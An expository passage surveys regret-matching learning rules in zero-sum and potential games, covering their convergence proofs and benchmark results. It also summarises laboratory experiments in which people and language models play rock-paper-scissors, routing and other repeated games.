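Cai and colleagues note that the average strategies converge under RM+, alternating RM+ and PRM+, with a duality gap that shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$. Alternating PRM+ performs best on most benchmark games, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that nobody has proved a general guarantee for either its average or its current strategies.

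### A three-by-three test

Cai and colleagues tested these four versions on a zero-sum game in which one player wants a high number and the other a low one:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Top** | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| **Middle** | 0 | 3 | −4 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the only equilibrium, Row plays the three rows with probabilities 1/12, 1/12 and 5/6, and Column plays the three columns with probabilities 1/3, 5/12 and 1/4. Every row averages ¼ against Column's mixture, and so does every column against Row's. The equilibrium is the same whether Row or Column wants the high number.

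Under RM+, PRM+ and alternating RM+, the duality gap of the current strategies was still around 0.1 after 100,000 rounds. The best pair of strategies from any round up to that point seemed to do no better. Alternating PRM+ reduced the gap to $10^{-10}$, the smallest value the experiment recorded, in about 1,000 rounds.

A gap of 0.1 is small compared with a payoff range of 7, and a finite run cannot prove that the gap would never shrink. The comparison is still informative, because the other versions were still moving after a hundred times as long as the fourth version took to solve the same game. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the order of updates can decide whether play settles, but their proof is for a different rule, which halves the prediction.

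The averages converged in this game, but slowly. Farina, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2023), in *Regret Matching+*, measured the gap of averages that weight round $t$ in proportion to $t$. Over the last million rounds it shrank like $T^{-0.497}$ under alternating RM+ and like $T^{-0.496}$ under PRM+, almost exactly the rate the theory guarantees. Both rules usually converge much faster in practice, and the slowest rate previously reported for RM+ was $T^{-0.74}$.

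### Small regrets, large jumps

Because regret matching responds only to the proportions between regrets, a single round can replace the whole strategy when the regrets are small.

Farina and colleagues give a sequence of payoffs that makes this happen in every round. The second action always earns 0, and the first earns −2, 1, −2, 2, −4, 4, −8, 8 and so on. An RM+ player starts with an even mixture. His totals after each round are (0, 1), (1, 1), (0, 2), (2, 2), (0, 4), (4, 4), so he alternates between the second action and an even mixture throughout the sequence. The payoffs grow as fast as his regrets, so the regrets never become large relative to the payoffs. For any fixed number of rounds, we can scale the sequence down so that all the payoffs lie between −1 and 1.

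Such jumps harm the jumping player's opponent, whose payoffs change sharply from round to round. They don't harm the player himself, because they happen only when his regrets are small. In the three-by-three game under PRM+, Farina and colleagues found that Row's strategy jumped periodically while Column's barely moved. Row's total regret stayed near zero, but Column's grew almost like $\sqrt T$. Column predicted that each round would resemble the last, and Row's jumps made that prediction wrong.

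The duality gap of the average strategies is the sum of the two players' average regrets, so Column's regret is enough to slow the convergence of both averages.

In the same game, one player still built up large regret under RM+ without prediction, even though both players' strategies changed smoothly. Farina and colleagues attribute this to the lack of prediction.

### Games with a strict equilibrium

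Cai and colleagues proved that if a two-player zero-sum game has a strict equilibrium, the current strategies of RM+ converge to it.

Part of the reason is an identity that also underlies several later results. Let $(x^*,y^*)$ be an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, $u$ Row's payoff and $v$ the value of the game. Take the regrets from round $t$, weight each player's by his equilibrium probabilities, and add them. The payoffs the players actually earned cancel, which leaves

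$$u(x^*,y^t)-u(x^t,y^*)\ge v-v=0.$$

The equilibrium-weighted regret therefore never falls. In matching pennies it is half the sum of all four regrets, and it stays constant because both players are indifferent at equilibrium.

At a strict equilibrium, every other action earns at least some amount $c$ less, so the weighted regret rises in each round by at least $c$ times the probability that the players put on other actions. Total regret grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, which means that the sum of these probabilities over $T$ rounds is at most a multiple of $\sqrt T$. Departures from equilibrium must therefore become rarer, and the full proof shows that they die out.

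Few games of interest have a strict equilibrium, and Cai and colleagues do not expect to find one in practice. Their three-by-three game shows that a unique equilibrium is not enough.

### Keeping the regrets away from zero

Farina and colleagues stabilise PRM+ by preventing the regrets from becoming too small. If a player's regrets always add up to at least $R_0$, one round can change his strategy only by an amount proportional to $1/R_0$. They propose two ways of ensuring this:

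- Stable PRM+ starts every regret at a positive amount and resets them all to that amount whenever none exceeds it. At a reset, the player has no positive regret since the previous one, so he loses nothing by forgetting those rounds.
- Smooth PRM+ cuts off the region where the regrets add up to less than 1. If an update leads into that region, the player moves to the nearest point outside it.

In games with any number of players, if all players use Stable PRM+, each player's total regret grows no faster than $T^{1/4}$. If all use Smooth PRM+, the sum of their total regrets stays below a constant, so in a two-player zero-sum game the gap of the average strategies shrinks like $1/T$.

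Both methods require a step size, a number that multiplies every payoff before the player adds it to his regrets. The right value depends on the scale of the payoffs. Regret matching needs no step size, which is one of its main conveniences.

### Looking one step ahead

Smooth PRM+ also makes the current strategies converge in two-player zero-sum games, as Cai and colleagues proved. So does extra-gradient RM+, which uses the same cut-off. In each round of extra-gradient RM+, the players first work out tentative new strategies. They then update again from where they started the round, using the payoffs that the tentative strategies would have produced.

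A small calculation shows why this turns an outward spiral into an inward one. Near a mixed equilibrium, each round moves play at right angles to the line joining it to the equilibrium. Let $\varepsilon$ be the length of that step as a fraction of the distance from equilibrium. In matching pennies, $\varepsilon=2/S$ if each player's regrets add up to $S$.

Put the equilibrium at $(0,0)$ and the players at $(1,0)$. An ordinary step takes them to $(1,\varepsilon)$, and the squared distance grows from 1 to $1+\varepsilon^2$. With a tentative step, they look at the direction of motion at $(1,\varepsilon)$, which has already turned slightly inward, and take that step from $(1,0)$. They arrive at $(1-\varepsilon^2,\varepsilon)$, and the squared distance is

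$$(1-\varepsilon^2)^2+\varepsilon^2=1-\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon^4.$$

This is less than 1 whenever $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the squared distance grows by 1% per round without the tentative step and shrinks by about 1% with it. Predicting from the previous round's payoffs has a similar effect, because it lets the players estimate how the payoffs are changing.

Cai and colleagues also prove that play cannot drift along a set of equilibria forever under either rule. Under extra-gradient RM+, the regrets never move farther from any equilibrium multiplied by a factor of at least 1. If the regrets kept returning near two different points, both points would therefore be equally far from each of these scaled equilibria. At most two points can satisfy this condition, and because the steps shrink to zero, the regrets cannot keep jumping between them and must converge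 to one.

The smallest gap so far shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$ under both rules. In the three-by-three game, both reached a gap of $10^{-10}$ in about 1,000 rounds. On 25 random games with 10 actions for one player and 15 for the other, the current strategies of both rules did far better than those of RM+, PRM+ and alternating RM+. Alternating PRM+, which has no such proof, did better still. Cai and colleagues picked the best of five step sizes for each rule that needed one, which favoured the rules with proofs.

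### Restarts, altered payoffs and forgetting

Restarts speed up convergence. In Cai and colleagues' restarted versions, the players occasionally discard the size of their regrets and restart from their current strategies. Within a fixed number of rounds, which depends on the game, they reach strategies half as far from the set of equilibria as where they started. Restarting at that point each time would make the distance shrink exponentially.

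The players don't know where the equilibria are, so they cannot identify that round directly. They restart when their own steps are short enough, since short steps imply a small gap. Cai and colleagues prove that the current strategies then converge exponentially.

Another remedy removes the indifference that allows play to drift. Suppose each player of matching pennies receives a small bonus for mixing evenly. If Row drifts from one half to two thirds while Column mixes evenly, Row earns slightly less and has a reason to return, so the loops become inward spirals. Cai and colleagues credit Meng and co-authors with a proof that RM+ converges in games with enough curvature of this kind.

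But the bonus usually moves the equilibrium. In the three-by-three game, a bonus for mixing would move Row's equilibrium strategy away from playing Bottom five times in six. Li and Huang (2026) report in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* that Perolat and colleagues (2021) and Liu and colleagues (2023) proved exponential convergence to the equilibrium of the altered game. For the original game, Perolat's group proved convergence without a rate, and Liu's group proved a rate slower than exponential.

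Forgetting past regrets addresses the problem in the swapped-payoffs example, where a thousand old rounds outweighed the new ones. Discounted regret matching shrinks past regrets in every round, and a restart erases them all. RM+ only resets negative regrets to zero.

According to Li and Huang, a 2024 theorem by Cai and co-authors shows that a learning rule must forget past regrets to some degree to guarantee a rate of convergence for its current strategies that holds in every game. A rule that retains all past regrets may still converge in each game, but its speed depends on the game, and convergence can be arbitrarily slow.

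### How the regret length sets the step size

The next group of rules keeps all past regrets and needs no step size. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) proposed the first of them, IREG-PRM+, in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*. They treat the length of the regret vector as the inverse of a step size, so the longer the vector is, the less one round can change the strategy.

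Under RM+, each round's regrets are perpendicular to the totals, so the vector of totals never gets shorter. Under PRM+, they are perpendicular to the adjusted totals, so the true totals can get shorter. When they do, the step size grows, which produces the jumps that Farina and colleagues describe.

IREG-PRM+ prevents this by adding the predicted payoffs to the regrets, then subtracting the same amount from every entry so that, after clipping, the vector has the same length as before. Suppose a player has regrets (3, 4), with length 5, and predicts payoffs of 1 and 0. Adding the prediction gives (4, 4), with length about 5.66. Subtracting 0.46 from both entries gives (3.54, 3.54), which restores the length to 5, and the player chooses the two actions with equal probability.

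If the prediction is right, the regrets don't change, so their length grows only when the player mispredicts. For example, if the first action earns 2 instead of the predicted 1, the prediction error is (1, 0). The player subtracts the error's average under his strategy, ½, from each entry and adds the result to his regrets. They become (4.04, 3.04), and their squared length rises from 25 to 25.5.

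Longer vectors mean smaller steps, smaller steps make the opponent's payoffs easier to predict, and better predictions slow the growth of the vectors. Li and Huang prove that in every two-player zero-sum game the lengths level off, using two facts:

- A player's mispredictions are at most proportional to how far his opponent moves between the tentative and the final strategy of a round. So the squared lengths grow by at most a multiple of the players' squared movements.
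- The players' total regrets cannot add up to less than zero in a zero-sum game. But each player's regret is at most the length of his vector minus a penalty for his own movements. The squared movements, added over all rounds, therefore come to at most a multiple of the two lengths.

Let $L$ be the sum of the two lengths, and $Q$ the sum of their squares in the first round where both players have some positive regret. Combining the two facts gives

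$$\tfrac12L^2\le Q+ML,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L\le M+\sqrt{M^2+2Q},$$

where $M$ depends on the payoffs, the numbers of actions and the lengths in that first round. Since the lengths never shrink and cannot exceed this bound, they converge. So does the step size, which no one had to choose.

### Settling on one equilibrium

Once the lengths have levelled off, the mispredictions go to zero and the current strategies approach the set of equilibria. Li and Huang then use the equilibrium-weighted regret to show that play does not drift within the set. For any equilibrium, this regret never falls and cannot exceed a maximum set by the two lengths. It reaches the maximum only if each player's regrets are proportional to his equilibrium probabilities. If play keeps returning to the neighbourhood of one equilibrium, the regret weighted by that equilibrium comes arbitrarily close to its maximum. Since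 it never falls, it stays close to the maximum, so the strategies must converge to that equilibrium.

Under ordinary regret matching in matching pennies, the regret vectors keep growing, which raises this maximum and leaves the weighted regret further below it. Scale-invariant rules stop the regret vectors from growing, and the gap closes.

The proof adapts an argument by Nguyen and colleagues, who proved that two rules with alternating updates converge to a single equilibrium. One is a scale-invariant rule that predicts from the previous round's payoffs. The other is the half-prediction rule. Its regret vector can still become shorter, but they show that a corrected version of the vector's squared length never falls, which is enough for the proof. Among rules that multiply the prediction by a fixed number, only a multiplier of one half satisfies their condition against every sequence of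 payoffs.

Sullins and Kash (2026), in *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction*, study the scale-invariant rule that predicts from the previous round. They prove that each player's total regret stays below a constant and that the current strategies approach the set of equilibria. Both results hold for simultaneous and alternating updates.

### How fast the strategies converge

Near a unique mixed equilibrium, the speed depends on the fraction $\varepsilon$ from the calculation above, which the final regret lengths determine. With more than two actions, play can rotate in several planes at once, each with its own $\varepsilon$. The equilibrium attracts nearby play only if every $\varepsilon$ is below a threshold.

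For IREG-PRM+, which takes a tentative step, Li and Huang find a threshold of 1, the same as in the calculation. Li and Huang (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Call Scale-Invariant Regret Matching*, study the rule that predicts from the previous round and needs only one evaluation of the payoffs per round. Its threshold is $1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.577, with simultaneous updates and 2/3 with alternating ones. The table gives the factor by which the distance from equilibrium changes per round, for one value of $\varepsilon$ at a time:

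| $\varepsilon$ | No prediction | Tentative step | Previous payoffs, simultaneous | Previous payoffs, alternating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 1.118 | 0.901 | 0.707 | 0.772 |
| 0.6 | 1.166 | 0.877 | 1.057 | 0.727 |
| 0.8 | 1.281 | 0.877 | 1.510 | 1.70 |

At small values of $\varepsilon$, alternating updates converge about twice as fast as simultaneous ones. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, alternating updates still converge, but simultaneous updates diverge. In large games, the slowest plane, usually the one with the smallest $\varepsilon$, determines the overall speed.

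When $\varepsilon$ is above the threshold, play near the equilibrium moves away from it for almost all starting points. The players then mispredict, their regret vectors grow, and $\varepsilon$ falls. Li and Huang observe this self-correction in every test, but it is an open question whether the vectors always end up long enough to bring $\varepsilon$ below the threshold.

As an exception, play can converge to an equilibrium with $\varepsilon$ above the threshold if the start is perfectly symmetrical. In one family of three-by-three games, players who start from zero regrets and compute exactly converge to the equilibrium with $\varepsilon=2.44$, far above the threshold. With ordinary computer arithmetic, rounding errors break the symmetry within ten rounds. Play then leaves the equilibrium, the regret vectors grow, and $\varepsilon$ ends up at 0.71. Li and Huang disturbed the players in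 240 runs after they had reached such an unstable limit, and all the runs ended below the threshold.

### Tests on random games

Li and Huang tested IREG-PRM+ on 216 random zero-sum games with 5, 20 or 50 actions per player. Each run lasted 200,000 rounds, or a million for the largest games. In the 184 games where they could measure the final $\varepsilon$ for the fastest plane, it was always below 1, with a median of 0.79 and a maximum of 0.9985. In the remaining games, the gap reached exactly zero after finitely many rounds. They could fit a rate of convergence in 155 games, and the median ratio of the predicted to the measured rate was 1.000.

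The rule with one evaluation per round was tested on 240 random games with 3 to 50 actions. All 163 games with a unique mixed equilibrium ended below the relevant threshold with both simultaneous and alternating updates. In 16 games, the alternating version ended between 0.577 and 2/3, where the simultaneous version should be unstable. Li and Huang checked this by rescaling the players' regrets so that $\varepsilon$ was between 0.60 and 0.65, disturbing them slightly, and restarting. Every simultaneous run moved away, while every alternating run stayed.

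They also counted the games, out of 240, in which each rule brought the gap of the current strategies below a target within 30,000 rounds and kept it there. The last three rules in the table use a step size.

| Rule | Gap below $10^{-6}$ | Gap below $10^{-10}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IREG-PRM+ (two evaluations per round) | 236 | 215 |
| Scale-invariant, previous payoffs, alternating | 228 | 204 |
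| Scale-invariant, previous payoffs, simultaneous | 218 | 188 |
| PRM+ | 167 | 147 |
| Smooth PRM+ | 200 | 179 |
| Smoothed RM+ with altered payoffs | 219 | 192 |
| Optimistic gradient descent, tuned for each game | 216 | 193 |

The simultaneous version without a step size therefore does about as well as gradient descent with a step size tuned for each game. Where Li and Huang could compare rates, its median rate was 72% of the tuned method's. Its rounds also take longer to compute, about six times as long as gradient descent's with 50 actions. IREG-PRM+ finished most often, but per evaluation it was slower than the one-evaluation rule in the smallest games and faster in the largest.

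Zhang and colleagues designed a version of gradient descent whose step size shrinks as prediction errors accumulate. It performed about as well as IREG-PRM+ on most benchmark games, so much of the practical advantage of regret matching over gradient methods may come from how it sets its own step size.

### Conditions behind these results

The proofs assume that both players use the same rule. Against an arbitrary opponent, a player can at best expect low regret, and Cai and colleagues note that extra-gradient RM+ does not guarantee even that. Its tentative steps also require cooperation, because each player must see the payoffs against a strategy the other has not yet played.

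The proofs also rely on the game being zero-sum, because in other games the players' regrets can add up to less than zero. Zhang and colleagues extend their results to harmonic games, which can have more than two players, but not to all games. These results do not guarantee that play settles in Shapley's game.

Finally, the players learn from exact expected payoffs. If they saw only randomly drawn actions, their predictions would keep failing even after the opponent's probabilities stopped changing, and the argument that the lengths level off would not apply. The experiments above are therefore much weaker evidence about players in an ordinary repeated game than about programs that compute equilibria.

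### Potential games

Clipping makes a much larger difference in potential games than in zero-sum ones. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues prove in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) that RM+ reaches current strategies from which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ within about $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds, times a constant that depends on the game. If the players' total regrets stay bounded, about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough. Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance for the gain, not the rotation speed of the previous sections. The result holds for any number of players, with simultaneous or alternating updates.

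With alternating updates, each change of strategy raises the potential, but by less when the player's regret vector is longer. With simultaneous updates, the players can overshoot, because each responds to strategies that the others are about to abandon. The overshooting eventually stops because the regret vectors grow as long as some player could gain by deviating, and once they are long enough, the steps are small enough for the potential to rise in every round. The steps do not become too small to make progress, since the vectors grow no faster than $\sqrt T$.

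Vanishing regret alone would not give this result, so the proof also uses the particular way in which RM+ turns regrets into strategies.

Ordinary regret matching can be exponentially slower. Anagnostides and colleagues construct two-player games in which each player has $m$ actions and both always receive the same payoff. If both players start by choosing every action with equal probability, regret matching needs at least on the order of $m^{cm}$ rounds, for some constant $c > 0$, to come close to a Nash equilibrium. This holds whether the players update simultaneously or in turn.

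The cause is the same delay as in the example of the swapped payoffs. At each stage, only one action would improve matters much, but its total regret is far below zero, so the players repeat what they are doing until that total becomes positive. Each wait is longer than the last because the next useful action has had more time to accumulate negative regret. RM+ avoids these waits by resetting negative totals to zero at every step.

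This does not contradict Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem that the averages eventually reach the set of Nash equilibria in two-player potential games, since the theorem does not bound how long that takes. In these games, the empirical distribution under regret matching comes within $\varepsilon$ of a coarse correlated equilibrium after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, while the current strategies take a number of rounds exponential in $1/\varepsilon$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of a Nash equilibrium.

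## Laboratory experiments with people and language models

Unlike in a simulation, experimenters don't know which learning rule a person or a language model follows, so they have to infer it from the choices. They can check whether play cycles and whether regret is small, and compare how well different learning rules predict the choices.

### Rotation in continuous time

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) had 88 students play versions of rock-paper-scissors in groups of eight. Each student chose a mixture of the three actions by clicking inside a triangle, and earned its average payoff against the mixtures of the other seven. A coloured map showed what every possible mixture would currently earn, so students could compare their own payoff with the alternatives.

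In the unstable game a tie pays 60, a win adds 6 or 12 to that, and a loss subtracts 30 or 60. In the stable game a tie pays 36, a win adds 30 or 60, and a loss subtracts 6 or 12. Both games have the same single equilibrium, in which players choose rock, paper and scissors with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½ and earn 48 on average. If the group's mix of choices moves steadily towards the best reply to itself, theory predicts that it will cycle forever in the unstable game, where losses outweigh wins, and spiral into the equilibrium in the stable one.

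Each of the 11 sessions had 25 periods of three minutes. In the slow version, a student's mixture took ten seconds to move from one pure action to another, and in the instant version it moved immediately. Two other versions split each period into 20 rounds of nine seconds, one allowing mixtures and the other only pure actions.

To measure rotation, Cason and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and counted how often the group's average mixture crossed it in each direction. The rotation index is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum, so 1 means every crossing went the same way. The last column below, calculated from the published average payoffs and frequencies, shows how much more the average student would have earned by always playing the best single action.

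| Game | Adjustment | Crossings forward, back | Rotation index | Mean squared distance from equilibrium | Average regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unstable | Slow | 8.3, 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.044 | 0.6 |
| Unstable | Instant | 30.3, 1.9 | 0.89 | 0.112 | 0.1 |
| Unstable | Rounds, mixed | 1.8, 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.089 | 0.9 |
| Unstable | Rounds, pure | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.129 | 1.0 |
| Stable | Slow | 9.3, 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.014 | 1.1 |
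| Stable | Instant | 24.1, 5.8 | 0.64 | 0.039 | 1.8 |
| Stable | Rounds, mixed | 2.1, 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.048 | 2.8 |
| Stable | Rounds, pure | 0.5, 0.7 | −0.04 | 0.093 | 4.7 |

Payoffs in each game span 72 points, so regret in the continuous versions is at most 2.5% of the range. Individual students may have had more regret, because the best single action can differ from student to student. In the unstable game, the groups kept rotating, had little regret and earned between 49.1 and 50.7 on average, more than the equilibrium payoff.

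A third game reversed the order in which the actions beat one another, and groups in the slow version rotated the other way, with an index of −0.94. The direction therefore came from the payoffs, not from a habit of clicking round the triangle.

The cycles in the stable game were smaller, but they persisted at about 0.1 from equilibrium instead of dying out as predicted. Cason and colleagues suggest that they persisted because the students adjusted in steps that were too large.

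The size of the cycles is some evidence about the learning rule. The replicator equation predicts that play in the unstable game spirals out to the edge of the triangle. If players always chose exact best replies, play would follow a loop with a mean squared distance of 0.187, but every group stayed well inside that loop. A model in which players choose best replies but often make mistakes fit the data best.

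### Rotation in separate rounds

Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, found rotation in the ordinary game too. They divided 360 students into 60 groups of six. Each group played 300 rounds, and its members were re-paired at random each round. After each round, students saw their own payoff and both actions. A tie paid 1, a loss 0 and a win $a$, which ranged from 1.1 to 100 between groups.

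The students chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%, close to the equilibrium. To detect rotation, Wang, Xu and Zhou plotted the numbers of students choosing each action as a point in a triangle. They added up the angles the point turned around the centre in each round to get a net number of laps. The table also gives the predictions of two models of individual choice.

| Payoff for a win | Laps per 100 rounds | Predicted from last result | Predicted from own last action only |
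| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.6 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.7 | −0.8 |

Groups completed between five and nine laps on average, from an excess of rock to an excess of paper, then scissors, then rock again. In 48 of the 59 groups analysed, the cycles ran in the expected direction. The researchers dropped one group whose members rarely changed action. Evolutionary theory predicts that cycles die out when a win pays more than 2, but the speed of the cycles did not depend significantly on the payoff and was slightly higher in the second half of the session.

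Rotation this slow is easy to miss. In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) had groups of 12 play four-action versions of the game for 80 or more rounds and found no cycles. At the speeds in the table, 80 rounds contain about two laps. The 2013 study also reported weak or no cycles in separate rounds. In *A Comment on “Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game”*, Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013) argue that the study's method of counting crossings contained two mathematical mistakes, and they find significant cycles in those rounds after correcting them.

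In the model in the third column of the table, each student reacts only to the last result. After a win, students mostly repeated their action. After a loss, if a win paid at least 2, they were most likely to switch to the action that would have beaten the opponent's last move. With these response rates, the model reproduces the speed of rotation. The rates come from the same groups whose rotation the model reproduces, so the agreement shows that such responses are enough to produce the cycles, but not that the model would predict the rotation of new groups.

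### Do regret-based models predict human choices?

In *Predicting Human Interactive Learning by Regret-Driven Neural Networks*, Marchiori and Warglien (2008) fitted learning models to experiments on 21 games that other researchers had run over more than 50 years. Each game had a single, fully mixed equilibrium and lasted at least 100 rounds.

The model is a one-layer neural network that takes the payoffs as inputs and produces a probability for each action. After each round, it moves towards the action that would have been best against the opponent's move, in proportion to the payoff the player missed by not choosing it. One version has a single free parameter and another has none.

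To predict each game, Marchiori and Warglien set the free parameters using the other 20 games. They scored the predictions by mean squared deviation, where lower is better:

- A version of fictitious play that includes regret scored 0.50.
- The two regret-driven networks scored 0.78 and 0.86.
- The best of the other models, which included reinforcement learning, experience-weighted attraction, the Nash equilibrium and random choice, scored 1.07.

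The network without free parameters ranked first on a second measure, the corrected Akaike criterion, which penalises models for extra parameters. The same network without the regret term did clearly worse, which is the study's most direct evidence that regret matters.

The ranking depends somewhat on the data. In an earlier comparison on 10 of the same games, with parameters estimated from other experiments, the version of fictitious play that ranked first here did no better than reinforcement learning. Marchiori and Warglien (2011) describe the accuracy of fictitious play and the regret-driven network as substantially the same.

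None of this tests regret matching itself. The network's regret compares each payoff with that of the best reply to the opponent's move in that round, whereas external regret compares the total payoff with what one fixed action would have earned over all rounds. At the equilibrium of matching pennies, a player loses half the rounds and earns 2 less than the best reply would have in each loss, so the network's regret averages 1 while external regret averages zero. The network's inputs also include the opponent's payoffs, which regret matching does not use.

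### Regret in language models

By 2026 the strongest language models exploited predictable opponents sooner than people did. Whether their regret falls when they play each other depends on the opponent, the game and how researchers present the history. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported the first systematic measurements, mainly with GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

In each round the model saw what every action had earned in every past round and stated a mixed strategy for the next. The prompt did not mention regret or show the payoff table. Park and colleagues tested whether average regret fell in more rounds than chance would explain. They also fitted total regret to a power of the number of rounds, where an exponent below 1 means that average regret shrinks.

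The models passed in most cases, including six standard two-player games and 100 random games with three or four players. Their regret was often lower than that of multiplicative weights or Hannan's method of adding random numbers. But a model can pass even if its regret falls slowly. In 500-round tests against random payoffs, with the history condensed to totals, GPT-4o's total regret grew roughly as the number of rounds to the power 0.85. At that rate, playing ten times as many rounds cuts average regret by only 29%. For multiplicative weights the power was about 0.6, so the same increase cuts it by 60%.

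GPT-4 failed against an opponent who saw its mixed strategy each round and then assigned a loss of 10 to the more likely of two actions and 0 to the other. A player facing this opponent expects to lose at least 5 per round, while always playing the better of the two actions would lose at most 5 per round on average. The player can therefore keep regret low only by staying close to an even mixture, and neither GPT-4 nor GPT-4 Turbo had regret that reliably shrank. GPT-4 did well on the strictly alternating payoffs on which fictitious play fails, because it predicted the alternation, but it failed when Park and colleagues added noise to a similar sequence.

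Newer models are much better at finding patterns. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, compared 411 people with four models in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors. The opponents were 15 simple bots with exploitable habits. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people and reached their final win rates sooner, though those rates were similar to people's. The open model GPT OSS 120B won less often as the game went on. All of them did little better than chance against the most complex of the fixed-rule bots.

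Low regret is not enough to beat such bots. Suppose a bot plays the move that beats the player's last one 90% of the time. A player who anticipates this averages at least 2.6 per round, because a win scores 3 and a loss −1. The bot's moves are then spread evenly, so any fixed action would have averaged about ⅔. The player's average regret is about −1.9, far below the limit of zero that Hannan consistency sets.

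Weaker models can fail at a much simpler task. *Position* (2024), a critique of tests of how well models understand other minds, describes open models that chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often against an opponent who played rock 100 times in a row. That is the equilibrium strategy, but always playing paper would have won every round. With payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, their average regret was about 1. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) changes the payoffs to distinguish equilibrium play from evenly spread choices, so that the equilibrium strategy is to play paper half the time.

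### When language models play each other

Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, had 18 copies of GPT-4o choose routes through a road network for 40 rounds. They varied whether each copy saw the full conversation or a summary, its payoffs or its regrets, and everyone's choices or only its own. Regret here is again the gap between the chosen route and the best route in each single round.

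In the first network, two identical roads get slower as more drivers use them, and in equilibrium nine drivers take each. With the full conversation, each road averaged almost exactly nine drivers over all rounds, but in a typical round most drivers chose the same road and only about 15% took the emptier one. With summaries, that share rose to about 40%, and regret was four to five times lower.

A second network added a bridge route that is never worse than the alternatives. In equilibrium all 18 drivers use it, even though this makes everyone slower.

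| Players | Average number on the bridge route |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, full conversation, payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.7 |
| Multiplicative weights | 13.9 |
| People, in an earlier experiment | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o, summary, regrets, own choices | 17.7 |

The same model can therefore look far from equilibrium or almost exactly at it, depending on the prompt. When the prompt reports regrets, the experimenter has already done part of a regret-based learner's calculation, so the last row is weak evidence that GPT-4o would compute regrets by itself.

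A player's choice frequencies can also match the equilibrium while its regret is large. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models play copies of themselves for 50 rounds. In matching pennies, when the three larger models answered without reasoning first, they alternated between heads and tails and so used each almost equally often. In some runs one player won every round. The loser's frequencies matched the equilibrium exactly, but it averaged −1 per round, while always playing the same side would have averaged 0, so its average regret was 1 per round.

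In the prisoner's dilemma, the same three models cooperated in every round. Each earned 3 per round but would have earned 5 by defecting against the same moves, so its regret was 2 per round. If both players had defected, as no-regret learners eventually do in this game, each would have earned only 1. Regret doesn't account for the other player's reaction, which matters here because a larger model's cooperation collapsed when the smallest model defected against it.

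The cooperation also disappeared when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced the words "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral labels. A rule based only on payoffs would behave the same with either set of labels.

### Why several rules fit the same choices

When a player loses with rock against paper, regret for scissors rises most because scissors would have won, so regret matching favours scissors. Multiplicative weights, fictitious play and best-replying to the opponent's last move also shift play towards scissors. After a win, all four rules favour the action just played. The responses that Wang, Xu and Zhou observed and the direction of rotation therefore fit all four rules.

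Low regret also doesn't show that a player is using regret matching. A player who always mixes evenly learns nothing, yet has almost no regret against an opponent whose choices are balanced. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) argues that models which forecast their opponents' moves and learn to best-reply to the forecasts will eventually reach a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Such models need not track regret.

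Fitting competing models to the choices can tell them apart only if they predict different choices. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) compares language models' choices in convention games with the predictions of fictitious play and reinforcement learning. If a partner mostly chooses A, A is the best reply and has also given the highest payoff, so both rules usually predict A. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), people and language models play rock-paper-scissors against opponents programmed to reason to a chosen depth, so the researchers know which rule the opponent follows.

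Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues used a search program to write models of the players. The simplest good models combine a table of action values with a forecast of the opponent's next move. This forecast is more detailed in the models of Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 than in the models of people. The researchers treat the models as hypotheses about behaviour, since a model can predict choices well without working the way the player does.

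Regret matching and fictitious play are especially hard to tell apart late in a game, when both choose best or nearly best replies to the frequencies of the opponent's past moves. But only regret matching depends on the player's own earnings. Two players who have faced the same moves but earned different amounts should choose the same action under fictitious play and may choose differently under regret matching. An experiment could create such pairs by playing the same recorded sequence of moves against both players.

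## Poker programs and advertising auctions

Programmers choose a poker program's learning rule, so it is known, and many of the strongest programs use a form of regret matching. Advertisers on search engines also play the same game repeatedly, but outsiders see only their bids and have to infer the rules behind them.

### A regret-matching learner at every decision point

Regret matching keeps a regret for every action. If an action in poker means a complete plan, with an instruction for every hand and every sequence of bets, there are far too many actions to track. Leduc hold'em, a test game with six cards, has only 288 decision points but more than $10^{86}$ plans, as Bowling, Burch and colleagues note in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015).

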